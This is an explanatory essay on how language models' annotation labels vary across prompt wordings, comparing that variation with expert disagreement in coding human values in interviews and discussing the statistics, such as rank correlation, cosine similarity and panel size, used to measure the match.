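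The second test changes the description and keeps the format line. A paraphrasing program called PEGASUS writes ten new versions of the description at each of 25 settings of its own temperature, from 0.1 to 5. Higher temperatures produce versions further from the original. The model labels the texts three times under each version, and alpha across the ten versions is the score for that setting.

At high settings some of the versions are garbled, which Barrie and colleagues intend. A score that drops sharply only at those settings suggests bad prompts, while one that drops sharply among sensible paraphrases suggests a fragile task. Only the sensible paraphrases test rephrasing in the strict sense. The score across paraphrases also contains sampling noise, so it needs to be compared with the score across identical runs. If alpha is 0.75 across paraphrases and 0.76 across identical runs, the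 wording probably had very little effect.

The main results come from GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so they are best treated as historical. Across 12 labelling tasks, most scores for repeated runs of the same prompt averaged above 0.8. Scores across paraphrases generally fell as the wording moved further from the original, and in some tasks they fell quickly even among the closest paraphrases.

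Barrie and colleagues reran the four least stable tasks on GPT-4o mini, a newer model, and its answers were more stable on three of them. On the fourth, which asked whether a voter chose Biden or Trump, the answers were about as unstable as before. The researchers had removed the voters' party and ideology from the profiles, and a better model could not make up for that.

In two of the other unstable tasks, the model labeled the tone of news articles. The description in their prompt listed only positive and negative as labels, but the format line also included neutral, and this inconsistency may have contributed to the instability. Human coders would probably also have disagreed about when to use neutral.

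Answer format caused a different problem when the model sorted survey responses by topic. The prompt asked for a code, such as 40 for the environment, but the model sometimes wrote a sentence naming the topic instead. The scores looked much worse until Barrie and colleagues filtered out these replies.

### How far prompts resemble coders

In this score, paraphrases stand in for different coders, and repeated runs of one prompt stand in for one coder labelling the same texts again. Barrie and colleagues say in a footnote that the analogy is in the structure of the task, and that a model's variation may not mimic a coder's.

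Different experts have different training and partly different blind spots, so when two of them agree, that is some evidence that the label is right. Paraphrases all test the same model, so any mistake it has learned can appear under every wording. High stability also doesn't imply that other models can reproduce the same labels, although Barrie and colleagues suggest it does. Two models could each be perfectly stable and still disagree, if under every prompt one labeled "Cheesehead" a football nickname and the other labeled it a slur.

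Using more prompts does not fix this. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) combined answers from several prompts by majority vote. For GPT-4o mini, labels from single prompts agreed 71% of the time, and labels from ten-prompt votes agreed 95% of the time. Liu notes that voting can also entrench a consistent error. The 95% figure may also overstate agreement, because the study had only 20 prompts for the task, and two random sets of ten would share five prompts on average.

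Prompts also have no natural population to sample from. A researcher who hires five trained coders can sensibly ask how five others with the same training would have labelled the texts, but nobody can list all the ways to word a question or say how often each should appear in a sample. Messing treats prompts as random draws from those a researcher might have used, which is convenient for calculating error bars. In practice, PEGASUS produced the prompts for Barrie and colleagues, another language model produced them for Subasic and colleagues, and one person produced them for Liu, who acknowledges that prompts by several researchers might have varied more.

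A size match, where the prompt spread is as large overall as the expert spread, is hard to interpret because a researcher could often enlarge the prompt spread by choosing bolder rewordings or shrink it by choosing tamer ones. It is also hard to correct for how far the wording has moved. Subasic and colleagues' prompts were all very close in meaning by an automatic measure, and among them closer pairs were no more likely to produce matching answers (the correlation was −0.11). A pattern match, where the same items have the largest spread among experts and among prompts, depends less on the choice of rewordings, since bolder ones could raise the spread on every item without changing which items have the largest.

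Researchers need a score for each item to test for a pattern match. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2025) defines sensitivity as the change in a model's predictions across rephrasings, which requires no correct labels. That suits value coding, where experts often disagree about which label is correct.

### The dispute over how much sensitivity is real

Researchers have reported for several years that small changes in a prompt cause large changes in performance. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this variation comes from how researchers score the answers. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The multiple-choice templates differed in whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers and in the form of reply they asked for, as well as in wording.

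A common way to score such questions is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options immediately after the prompt, ignoring its written reply. This can produce the wrong score if the template leads the model to begin with a phrase like "I have chosen" before giving its answer. Hua and colleagues compared this method with using a judge, a second model that reads the whole reply and decides whether it matches the correct answer. On a school science exam, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the first method, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points.

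This is strong evidence that scoring had exaggerated how much accuracy depends on prompt wording, but accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Three students checked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was only 52%. For Gemma 2 on the school exam it was 86%, so about one question in seven changed between right and wrong, but overall accuracy hardly moved because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Hua and colleagues reasonably count this as stability for ranking models, but the questions that changed are relevant to someone looking for unstable passages.

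Their judge's task was also easy, since it only had to match a reply to a known answer, and it agreed closely with the students. Judges that grade on a scale are less dependable. When Subasic and colleagues reworded the instructions for rating an answer's correctness from 1 to 5, agreement across wordings averaged 0.47. Value coding has no answer key for a judge to use.

Liu reached a less reassuring conclusion with 20 prompts meant to differ only in wording. One task was to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a location or an entity. GPT-4o mini got 80.8% right when told to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer, but 54.6% when asked what kind of answer the questioner would expect. Llama 3.1, a small open model, scored between 39.2% and 75.6%, depending on the prompt.

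| | Hua and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Exam questions, mathematics, factual and reading questions | Sorting questions by answer type; grading political statements for truth |
| Models | Seven, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) |
| Prompts | 12 per task, some with a different answer format | 20 per task, intended to differ only in wording |
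| Scoring | Rigid matching compared with a judge that reads the reply | Agreement between prompts, and accuracy against existing labels |
| Main finding | Accuracy is nearly constant under the judge | Accuracy and labels shift widely when sorting questions |

Liu concludes that models are unstable on tasks that call for interpretation but stable on tasks anchored in factual knowledge. The evidence for stability is that scores were nearly constant on the second task, grading statements on a six-step scale of truth. But those scores allow partial credit, so two answers one step apart count as 80% agreement if the steps are evenly spaced. When Liu required identical labels, agreement between pairs of prompts ranged from 46% to 71%, which is no better than the average for sorting questions. The level of disagreement was fairly constant across pairs, but the labels often changed with the prompt.

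The prompts for grading statements also defined every label, whereas those for sorting questions only listed them, so the model had to work out how to tell an "entity" from a "description". The published examples for sorting questions lack the instruction to return only the label, which the reworded prompts for grading statements include. Some of the variation could therefore come from how labels were extracted from longer replies, a problem that Hua and colleagues describe. Liu does not report how often the labels changed on repeated runs of the same prompt, so the amount of variation due to noise is unknown, though a temperature of 0 should have kept it small.

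Other experiments support the idea that minimal instructions cause much of the variation. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared bare prompts with ones that state the task and the possible answers, using small open models. On multiple-choice questions, performance varied by 20–30% across the bare prompts and by 2–3% across the fuller ones. The benefit was less reliable for classifying text, and on news topics the fuller prompts sometimes did worse.

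Çelebi and Penczynski gave newer models entire codebooks from economics experiments, at 1,000 to 1,500 words each. In one task, models judged how many steps ahead a player was thinking. GPT 5.4, released in March 2026, matched the human label on 81.3% of messages with the full codebook and 47.4% with a one-line instruction. The researchers then reworded the codebook by translating it into Turkish or German and back. With no worked examples in the prompt, this changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for all four models. They conclude that sensitivity to wording probably comes from small models or prompts with too little detail, and that a prompt is likely to contain enough detail if rewording it barely changes the results.

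This suggests that, when coding values, a model given the experts' full codebook may vary much less across prompt wordings than one given only the names of the ten values. The codebook would also remove a kind of variation that has little to do with expert disagreement, since experts who know the definition of benevolence do not have to guess it.

Çelebi and Penczynski tested only messages on which both human annotators had agreed. In one task, recognising promises, the annotators' alpha was just 0.48 before they resolved their disagreements. The statistical test also compared only how often each prompt was right, so changes in opposite directions cancelled out, as they did for Hua and colleagues. GPT 5.4 may be steady on the agreed messages and still change its answers on the disputed ones, as we would expect if models vary where humans disagree.

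## The direct test on values in twelve interviews

In a March 2026 study, Kostina and colleagues kept the kind of disputed material that Çelebi and Penczynski left out. They compared how experts disagreed over a set of long interviews with how four language models' answers changed from prompt to prompt.

### Interviews, experts and prompts

The test used English translations of twelve interviews from China, each about two hours long. Ethnographers and economists use open-ended interviews like these to learn why people handle money the way they do. Six experts coded the twelve interviews, starting from the 58 narrower Schwartz values. Both the experts and the models had to list, in order, the three broad values that mattered most in each interview.

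The experts' alpha was 0.389, far below the 0.8 that Barrie and colleagues look for, but not unusual for this kind of work. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) describes news articles and party manifestos in which 66 annotators marked Schwartz values, with an alpha of 0.486 overall and between 0.340 and 0.680 depending on the language. Those annotators marked passages. Kostina and colleagues' experts had to judge which values mattered most as well as which were present, because two hours of talk will contain something about nearly every value.

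The models were Llama 3.3, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3 and one from DeepSeek. All four are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and all are well behind the best current models. Each received four prompts:

- The baseline prompt asked for a prioritised list of the ten values, with explanations.
- The profile prompt added a short summary of the interviewee's background.
- The objectivity prompt kept that summary and told the model to stay objective because "there are no good or bad values".
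- The bottom-up prompt imitated the experts' procedure, starting from the 58 narrower values and working up to the ten.

Each model answered each prompt twice, once with the whole transcript and once with the transcript split into segments of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the split version, a further prompt combined the segment answers into one. This made eight configurations per model.

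The eight setups differ in the information they give the model, the procedure, or how much text the model reads at once, so none is a paraphrase of another. The closest to a rewording is the added sentence about objectivity. The study therefore tests whether a model's answers vary across reasonable ways of setting up the task, and only indirectly whether they vary across wordings.

### Three comparisons on an invented interview

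Kostina and colleagues compared models with experts in three ways, and a model can do well on one and fail another. Suppose ten experts each choose three of five values for one interview, and two models each do the same under 20 prompts. A value scores 1 each time an expert or model chooses it and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of its scores, across the experts or across one model's prompts, is 0 if the choice is unanimous and 0.5 if it is evenly split.

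| Value | Experts: share choosing it | Experts: SD | Model A: share | Model A: SD | Model B: share | Model B: SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 100% | 0 | 60% | 0.49 | 100% | 0 |
| Benevolence | 90% | 0.30 | 50% | 0.50 | 95% | 0.22 |
| Achievement | 50% | 0.50 | 100% | 0 | 80% | 0.40 |
| Self-direction | 40% | 0.49 | 80% | 0.40 | 15% | 0.36 |
| Tradition | 20% | 0.40 | 10% | 0.30 | 10% | 0.30 |

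An average match means that the model and the experts choose the same values equally often. Kostina and colleagues measured it with cosine similarity, which treats the two columns of shares as arrows and asks how nearly they point the same way. If e is the experts' share for a value and m the model's,

cosine = Σ(e × m) ÷ (√Σe² × √Σm²)

The result is 1 when the shares are in the same proportions and 0 when the model chooses only values that no expert chose. Model A gets 0.84 and Model B 0.97.

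The size match compares medians, taken across each value's standard deviation. In the example, the experts' median is 0.40. Model A matches it exactly, while Model B's median is 0.30, so Model B varies less than the experts do.

The pattern match is the one that bears on whether models vary where experts disagree. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the values from least to most spread in each group and compares the ranks:

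rho = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. In the example, the experts agree completely about security and split evenly on achievement. Model A's answers vary on security but not on achievement, and its rho is −0.80. Model B's answers vary less than the experts' overall, but its spreads rank the values in the same order, so its rho is 1.

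The experts were nearly unanimous on Model A's least stable values, so instability would be a poor guide to which values to send to a second expert. Someone who looked only at the size of the model's spread would miss this and conclude that it had captured the experts' uncertainty.

### Results for the four models

Kostina and colleagues made these comparisons within each interview, across the ten values. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which means redrawing the set of interviews at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha across prompts for each model and across coders for the experts.

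| | Average match (cosine) | Size of spread (median SD) | Pattern match (rho) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 0.252 (0.155–0.338) | – | 0.389 |
| Qwen | 0.833 (0.793–0.868) | 0.202 (0.133–0.270) | 0.457 (0.345–0.579) | 0.548 |
| Mistral | 0.817 (0.741–0.879) | 0.280 (0.232–0.314) | 0.379 (0.220–0.532) | 0.393 |
| Llama | 0.795 (0.732–0.856) | 0.147 (0.089–0.205) | 0.328 (0.257–0.400) | 0.540 |
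| DeepSeek | 0.552 (0.454–0.645) | 0.254 (0.199–0.303) | 0.309 (0.135–0.469) | 0.128 |

Three of the four models choose roughly the same values as the experts. All four show a modest pattern match, with intervals entirely above zero. Even for Qwen, the ranking of the experts' spreads accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of the model's spreads (0.457² ≈ 0.21).

Part of that correlation probably comes from easy cases. A typical interview will include values that no expert and no prompt puts in the top three, and this shared lack of variation raises rho even if the model is no guide to the values that people argue about. But six experts give only a rough estimate of how contested a value is, and that error tends to lower the correlation. A second panel of six would not have reproduced the first panel's ranking exactly. Kostina and colleagues report how well experts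 predict one another's choices but give no such benchmark for the pattern correlation, so it is hard to say whether 0.457 is far from the best any model could do.

The order of the models is also uncertain. Qwen has the highest rho and DeepSeek the lowest, but all four intervals include 0.37. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the models are equally good, particularly as all four were tested on the same interviews. Bootstrapping the difference between two models would be a sharper test. On the published figures, only DeepSeek clearly differs from the others, with a lower average match. Its cosine interval ends at 0.645, below the lowest bound among the others, 0.732.

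The correlation also compares values only within each interview. A high rho would help a research team see that benevolence, for example, was the doubtful choice in a particular transcript, but not which of the twelve transcripts most needed a second coder or which passage caused the doubt.

### DeepSeek and the size of its spread

DeepSeek's median standard deviation, 0.254, is almost identical to the experts' 0.252 and the closest of the four models. Yet DeepSeek has the weakest average match and the lowest pattern correlation. Its answers vary largely on different values from the experts' answers, as Model A's do in the invented example. If Kostina and colleagues had reported only the size of the spread, DeepSeek would have looked like the best stand-in for a panel of experts.

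DeepSeek's pattern correlation is barely lower than Llama's, however, so it is not uniquely bad at varying where the experts disagree. It stands out because its answers are poor. Kostina and colleagues scored accuracy partly with F1, which for two lists of three values is the share they have in common. Picking three of the ten values at random would match an expert on 0.9 of them on average, for an F1 of 30%. DeepSeek averaged 24.9%.

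A score below blind guessing suggests that DeepSeek's answers did not come from a subtle reading of the interviews. DeepSeek may have favoured values that the experts rarely chose, or some of its replies may have been unusable. If blank or garbled replies counted as choosing nothing, they would also have created spread, because a value would score 1 under the prompts that worked and 0 under those that failed. Either way, the agreement with the experts on size looks like a coincidence.

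Whether DeepSeek varies across prompts as much as the experts disagree with one another depends on the measure. They match by median, but by alpha DeepSeek is much less consistent across prompts (0.128) than the experts are with one another (0.389), and the model closest to the experts is Mistral, at 0.393. The two measures can disagree because a median describes only the middle of the ten values. A model that varies widely on four values can have the same median as one that varies slightly on the same four, but alpha reflects the difference.

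### Whether overconfidence explains the weak match

Kostina and colleagues noticed that Llama and Qwen vary less across prompts than the experts differ from one another. They took this as a sign of systematic overconfidence and suggested that it explains why the patterns match only weakly.

The problem with this explanation is that rank correlation ignores the overall amount of variation, as the paper itself points out a few paragraphs earlier. Halving the spread of every value leaves the ranking, and therefore rho, unchanged. Model B in the example is overconfident about all four values it varies on, yet it still matches the experts' pattern perfectly.

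The results don't fit the explanation well either. From steadiest to least steady, the models are Llama (pattern correlation 0.328), Qwen (0.457), DeepSeek (0.309) and Mistral (0.379). Qwen, the second steadiest, matches best, and Mistral, which varies more than the experts, matches second best. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show no sign that steadier models match worse.

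It is also unclear how many of these models are overconfident. The interval for the experts' spread runs from 0.155 to 0.338, which includes the estimates for Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Only Llama's estimate, 0.147, falls just below it.

A more limited version of the explanation could be right. If a model gives the same answer under all eight configurations for most values, those values tie for last place and the ranking gives very little information about them. Epstein and colleagues had a similar problem using Spearman's correlation on people's ratings of 19 values, most of which were zero. Two raters who each saw a trace of a single, different value got a correlation of −0.05 although they agreed on the other 17, and no correlation could be calculated when a rater marked nothing. With ten values, a model whose answers vary on only one value while the experts split only on another would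 get −0.11. Extreme steadiness could lower a model's rho in this way, and this may be part of what happened with Llama. But a low rho caused by ties doesn't show that the model is confident about the wrong values, and more prompts or repeated runs might reduce the ties.

A simpler possibility is that much of the models' variation has different causes from the experts' disagreement. A summary of the interviewee's life may draw attention to one value, and splitting the transcript may favour whichever values come up in the most segments. Neither effect has an obvious counterpart when two experts disagree after reading the same interview. Kostina and colleagues could check this with their existing data by calculating the pattern correlation for pairs of configurations that differ in only one respect.

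### Accuracy and the human ceiling

The study also compared each model's top three values with the experts' choices. The benchmark was the human ceiling, the score experts reach when compared with one another. Jaccard similarity divides the number of values two lists share by the number of distinct values across both, so two lists of three with two values in common have a Jaccard similarity of 50% and an F1 of 67%. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) also accounts for order, giving more weight to the top of the list.

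| | F1 | Jaccard | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.2% | 44.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen | 56.6% | 44.0% | 37.1% |
| Llama | 52.1% | 40.0% | 34.7% |
| Mistral | 50.3% | 38.3% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek | 24.9% | 16.8% | 17.9% |

Qwen scores within two points of the experts on choosing the three values but 15 points below them on ordering the values. In a similar result on short Russian texts, Chetvergov and colleagues found that when a model's first choice was wrong, the reference value was its second or third choice 67.7% of the time. Models in both studies often identify the right values but are less accurate about which comes first.

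The human ceiling is 58.2%, so two experts typically share fewer than two of their three values. A model can therefore match an expert on this test and still disagree with another expert about one or two values in every interview. Qwen's result would be more impressive if the ceiling were higher.

Kostina and colleagues also gave standard deviations for these scores, and this is where their account of prompt sensitivity runs into trouble. The deviations for F1 are between 25 and 27 percentage points for every model. The paper describes them as the variation across the eight configurations, after averaging over the interviews, and concludes that the models are highly sensitive to prompting. But it also gives the average F1 for each configuration, pooled over the four models:

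| Prompt | Whole transcript | Split transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| Profile | 49.0% | 45.8% |
| Profile and objectivity | 44.7% | 46.7% |
| Bottom-up | 46.1% | 41.3% |

These averages run only from 41% to 49%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If each model's average moved by about 25 points from prompt to prompt, independently of the others, the pooled averages would have a standard deviation of about 13. Pooling can hide real effects when a prompt helps one model and hurts another, but to bring the standard deviation down to 2, the four models' gains and losses would have to cancel almost exactly under all eight configurations.

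The deviations are much more likely to reflect mostly differences between interviews. Agreement with one expert on three values can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so scores for single interviews vary widely. Even blind guessing would give a standard deviation of about 23 points. The experts' own scores have a standard deviation of 22.6 points, even though they involved no changes in prompt wording.

Alpha is better evidence of prompt sensitivity in the study than accuracy because it compares the labels themselves. Accuracy can stay level while answers change, as Hua and colleagues found with exam questions. Qwen and Llama, the two steadiest models, had an alpha of about 0.54 across prompts, so their labels changed a good deal. The experts' alpha was 0.389, which means the two models' labels varied somewhat less from prompt to prompt than the experts' labels did from one expert to another.

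The pooled averages give little reason to prefer any of the prompts. Kostina and colleagues single out the profile prompt with the whole transcript as the best, at 49.0%, but each average covers only twelve interviews and four models, so a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance. More surprisingly, the bottom-up prompt, which most resembles what the experts did, did not bring the models' coding closer to the experts' with whole transcripts and had the lowest score with split ones.

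Combining models looked more promising. Kostina and colleagues gave the same prompt to three models at a time and merged their lists. Majority voting raised F1 by 9.5 points over the average of the separate models, but that average includes DeepSeek. Adding 9.5 points to the overall mean of 46.0% gives about 55.5%, slightly less than Qwen achieved alone. Voting seems to have helped more by limiting the effect of a bad model than by improving on a good one.

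### The extra security labels

All four models put security in the top three much more often than the experts did. Because each list has only three places, every extra security label pushed out another value. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up a concern the experts overlooked, or may have learned a bias towards security from their training.

Evidence from other studies doesn't point to a general bias. The models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested mistook conformity for security in 16.5% of conformity texts, but security for conformity in only 1.9% of security texts. Yet they also tended to mistake security for power, and the conservative values (security, conformity and tradition) together made up 26.9% of their labels, compared with 29.9% of the reference labels.

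Counts of security can also depend on which model does the labelling. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares the values that GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash identified in the same one-line morals of stories. Gemini identified more values overall, and the gap was especially large for security, self-direction and achievement. GPT-4o assigned none of the ten values to 35.9% of the morals written by people, compared with 4.8% for Gemini. Yeste and Rosso found that labels from Gemma 2, a small open model, put the total number of value mentions off by 54% to 86%, depending on how they used the model. But a tendency to assign more labels cannot explain the excess in the interviews, because each model could assign only three. All four models in the interview test also erred in the same direction, which suggests a cause in the task or the material.

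One possible explanation for the excess of security labels is the subject of the interviews. A person who talks about money for two hours will probably mention savings, debts and risks, and a model choosing from ten broad values may label all of these as security. An expert who starts from 58 narrower values has other options, including "responsible", which counts towards benevolence. If this explanation is right, the excess should shrink under the bottom-up prompt, where the models also started from the narrower values. Comparing security counts across the four prompts would test this.

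The experts' count, which serves as the baseline, may also depend on their own values. Epstein and colleagues found that how strongly people held a value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post for eight of the 19 values, including personal and societal security. Six experts who weren't much concerned with security might overlook it in an interview, and a different six might have come closer to the models.

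How closely models agree with experts cannot settle which is right when they differ. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained human coders and five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, applied a codebook of 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant. Average Jaccard similarity was 0.52 between the human coders and 0.30 between humans and models, which would normally count against the models. The researchers then showed an education specialist pairs of codings without revealing who had produced them. When the specialist preferred one coding in a human–model pair, it was the human's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance. For several codes, the specialist sided with a model against a reading that the human coders shared.

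That was one specialist's judgment, and it concerned teaching rather than values, so it doesn't show that the extra security labels are correct. But it suggests a way to check them. An expert who took no part in the coding could read the disputed interviews alongside two unlabelled lists of values, one with security and one without, and say which fits better.

### Closed models

Kostina and colleagues tested no closed models, which companies offer only through their own services and which include the strongest current models. They plan to add some in later work, along with more interviews and cleaner transcripts. The studies that gave closed models comparable coding tasks did not compare prompt wordings. Epstein and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.165 between GPT-4o's ratings of values and an individual's, compared with 0.201 between two people's. Liu and colleagues gave every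 model the same prompt, and when they ran four of the models again, the share of messages that received exactly the same codes ranged from 71.1% to 99.2%.

A newer model might well match the experts' average more closely than Qwen did, but it could be harder to measure whether its answers vary where the experts disagree. If its top three values hardly change across eight configurations, most of the ten values will show no variation to rank. A follow-up would then need many more prompts, or the probabilities that the model assigns to each value, to show where it comes close to changing its answer.

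## Statistical errors that create or hide a match

Common features of this kind of data, such as yes/no labels, small panels and forced choices, can distort the correlation between expert spread and prompt spread. The correlation can be high even when a model's answers vary on passages where experts agree, or low even when they vary on the passages where experts disagree. Researchers can correct for most of these distortions, or at least measure them, without collecting new labels.

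### How the average fixes the spread

With yes/no labels, the average determines the spread. If a share p of the experts choose a value, the standard deviation of their labels is √(p(1−p)), which is 0.30 when p is 0.1, 0.46 when p is 0.3 and 0.50 when p is 0.5. In *Sidelining the Mean*, Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues (2018) propose a general correction for bounded scales: divide the observed standard deviation by the largest one possible at that average. For yes/no data the result is always 1, so the spread adds no information beyond the average.

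A model that chooses each value as often as the experts do will therefore have a perfect pattern match. The pattern match is still useful to a team looking for contested passages, but reporting it and the average match as two findings counts one finding twice. The reverse doesn't hold, because shares of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance, as Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*. A model could match the pattern of expert disagreement perfectly while giving the opposite majority answer on every item.

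Researchers who compare items with similar averages need a measure of variation that the average doesn't determine. Expert spread doesn't qualify, because two values that 30% of experts chose have the same spread, which leaves nothing to correlate. The prompt effect is one such measure, and researchers can separate it from sampling noise by running each wording many times. Suppose a model picks each of two values in 30% of all its runs, while experts split evenly on the first and unanimously reject the second. If rewording matters more where experts disagree, the prompt effect should be larger for the first value.

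Graded ratings also help. If experts rate how strongly a passage expresses security from 0 to 4 and the average is 2, the standard deviation can be anywhere from 0 to 2, so the correction by Mestdagh and colleagues can distinguish items that have the same average but different spreads. Near the ends of the scale, the largest possible standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies measurement error. Mestdagh and colleagues suggest giving items with averages there less weight.

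### Values that nobody chooses

When no expert chooses a value and the model doesn't choose it under any prompt wording, its spread is zero among both the experts and the prompts. Such values tie for the lowest rank in both rankings, which probably raised rho in the interview study. The table shows the average rho that these ties produce when there are ten values in total and the spreads of the remaining values are unrelated.

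| Values with zero spread on both sides | Average rho |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.86 |

Two such values are enough to bring rho above 0.457, the best result in the interview study. With five, rho would be 0.72 even if the model ranked the other five in the exact reverse of the experts' order.

Some researchers leave out the easy cases. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* compares finer categories of stigma only on the 19 texts that every annotator had marked as stigmatising. Leaving out a value only when both sides ignore it causes a different problem. It discards agreements and keeps every disagreement, which lowers rho.

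Shuffling the interviews avoids both problems. Researchers correlate the model's spreads for one interview with the experts' spreads for another, which gives 132 mismatched pairs for twelve interviews. Every value keeps its average across the set, so the mismatched pairs show how much correlation comes from some values being generally contested and others generally irrelevant. If rho averages 0.46 for the correct pairs and 0.40 for the mismatched ones, only 0.06 depends on what the interviewees said. To test whether that difference could be due to chance, researchers can reassign the interviews at random a few thousand times and count how often the average rho is at least as high as for the correct pairs.

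### Why cosine similarity starts high

Cosine similarity has a similar problem when it measures average match. Shares are never negative, so two sets of them always point in broadly the same direction. Suppose the experts' shares for ten values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. A model that spreads its choices evenly, picking every value 30% of the time, scores

cosine = (0.3 × 3.0) ÷ (√1.96 × √0.9) ≈ 0.68

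Even if the experts all agreed on the same three values, the even spread would score 0.55. With only eight prompts, random picks are uneven and score about 0.60 in this example. DeepSeek's 0.552 in the interview study is therefore close to the score expected from guessing.

Subtracting the overall average of 0.3 from every share before calculating the cosine removes this baseline similarity and turns the measure into an ordinary correlation. For example, a model that always picks the experts' two favourite values and a third that no expert chose has a raw cosine of 0.70, barely above the 0.68 for an even spread. After the subtraction, it scores 0.54, while random picks average about zero.

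A tougher baseline is the experts' average shares from the other interviews. This baseline doesn't use the transcript, so if a model can't beat it, the model's score is evidence only that it picks values that are popular in general.

### What a small panel misses

If one expert in ten would choose a value, there is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that all six experts on a panel leave it out and their labels show no disagreement about it.

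| Experts on the panel | Unanimous if 10% would choose the value | Unanimous if 20% would | Unanimous if 50% would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 52% | 25% |
| 6 | 53% | 26% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 12% | 1% | almost never |

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* uses three human coders per text to separate texts that divide people from texts that don't. According to the table, all three coders will agree on many texts that a real minority of people would read differently. Counting those texts as unanimous makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

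Small panels also understate disagreement. On average, the variance among n coders is only (n − 1)/n of the true value, so it is a sixth too low with six experts and an eighth too low with eight prompts. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects the average, though a unanimous item stays at zero. Small panels also underestimate entropy. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the shortfall as roughly (K − 1) ÷ (2n ln 2) bits, where K is the number of labels effectively in use. That is about 0.12 bits for six coders answering yes or no, and nearly 1 bit for three coders choosing among five emotions.

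Comparing panels of very different sizes can create a mismatch even when their members are equally likely to dissent. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight image classifiers with human annotators. On photos of animals and vehicles, with 51 annotators per photo, the models were unanimous on 83.5% of the images and the people on only 35.7%. Singh and Pakrashi conclude that models decide confidently where people see ambiguity, but panel size alone could produce nearly the whole gap. If every person and every model independently had the same 2% chance of departing from the usual label, 51 people would be unanimous on 0.98⁵¹, or 35.7%, of the photos, and eight models on 0.98⁸, or 85.1%.

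Some of the human disagreement in that study is surely real. People's second choices tended to be look-alikes, such as a deer for a horse, whereas random slips would be more scattered. Panel size also explains much less of the result for facial expressions, where at most ten people labelled each image. They were unanimous on 28.0% of the images, compared with 56.3% for the models. A fair count for the photos would repeatedly draw eight of the 51 annotators at random and compare those panels with the eight models.

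### Noisy spreads and the split-panel ceiling

Small panels also make each item's spread a noisy measurement, and noise weakens correlations. The reliability of a set of spreads is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between items. The expected correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of expert spread × reliability of prompt spread)

If the two reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the square root of their product is about 0.55. We would then expect a correlation of only about 0.55 for a model whose answers varied exactly where experts disagree, and an observed correlation of 0.40 would suggest a true one of about 0.73. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) correlates the standard deviation of human ratings with that of a model's ratings and reports mostly weak correlations. Without the reliabilities, it's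 hard to tell whether such correlations reflect a weak match or noisy measurement.

Kostina and colleagues built a human ceiling for accuracy by comparing each expert with the rest. That method can't work for a pattern match, because one expert's single set of labels has no spread. Researchers can instead divide a panel of six into two trios, which can be done in ten ways. For each split, they calculate every value's spread within each trio and correlate the two sets of spreads. They then average the correlations over the ten splits and all the interviews.

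Suppose that average is 0.33. This is the reliability of a trio's spreads, and a standard correction for doubling the panel, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability for all six:

2 × 0.33 ÷ (1 + 0.33) ≈ 0.50

Researchers can use the same splits more simply, and without a correction, by correlating the model's spreads with those of each of the 20 possible trios and comparing the average with 0.33. If the model also scores about 0.33, its prompts predict three experts' disagreements as well as three other experts do. Three yes/no labels are either unanimous or split two to one, so any single split gives a crude result, and a trio that agrees on everything has no variation to correlate. The comparison should therefore use the average over many interviews.

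A model can score above the ceiling. Noise-free predictions would correlate with a trio's spreads at √0.33, or 0.57, compared with 0.33 for another trio's noisy spreads. Inoshita makes the same point about accuracy, citing simulations in which agreement between annotators did not cap a model's performance. Inoshita also computes the ceiling from one half of the panel and scores the model on the other, so that one annotator's slip can't affect both. Even so, estimates from few annotators are unstable. Depending on the method, the estimated share of one emotion classifier's errors that human disagreement made unavoidable ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%.

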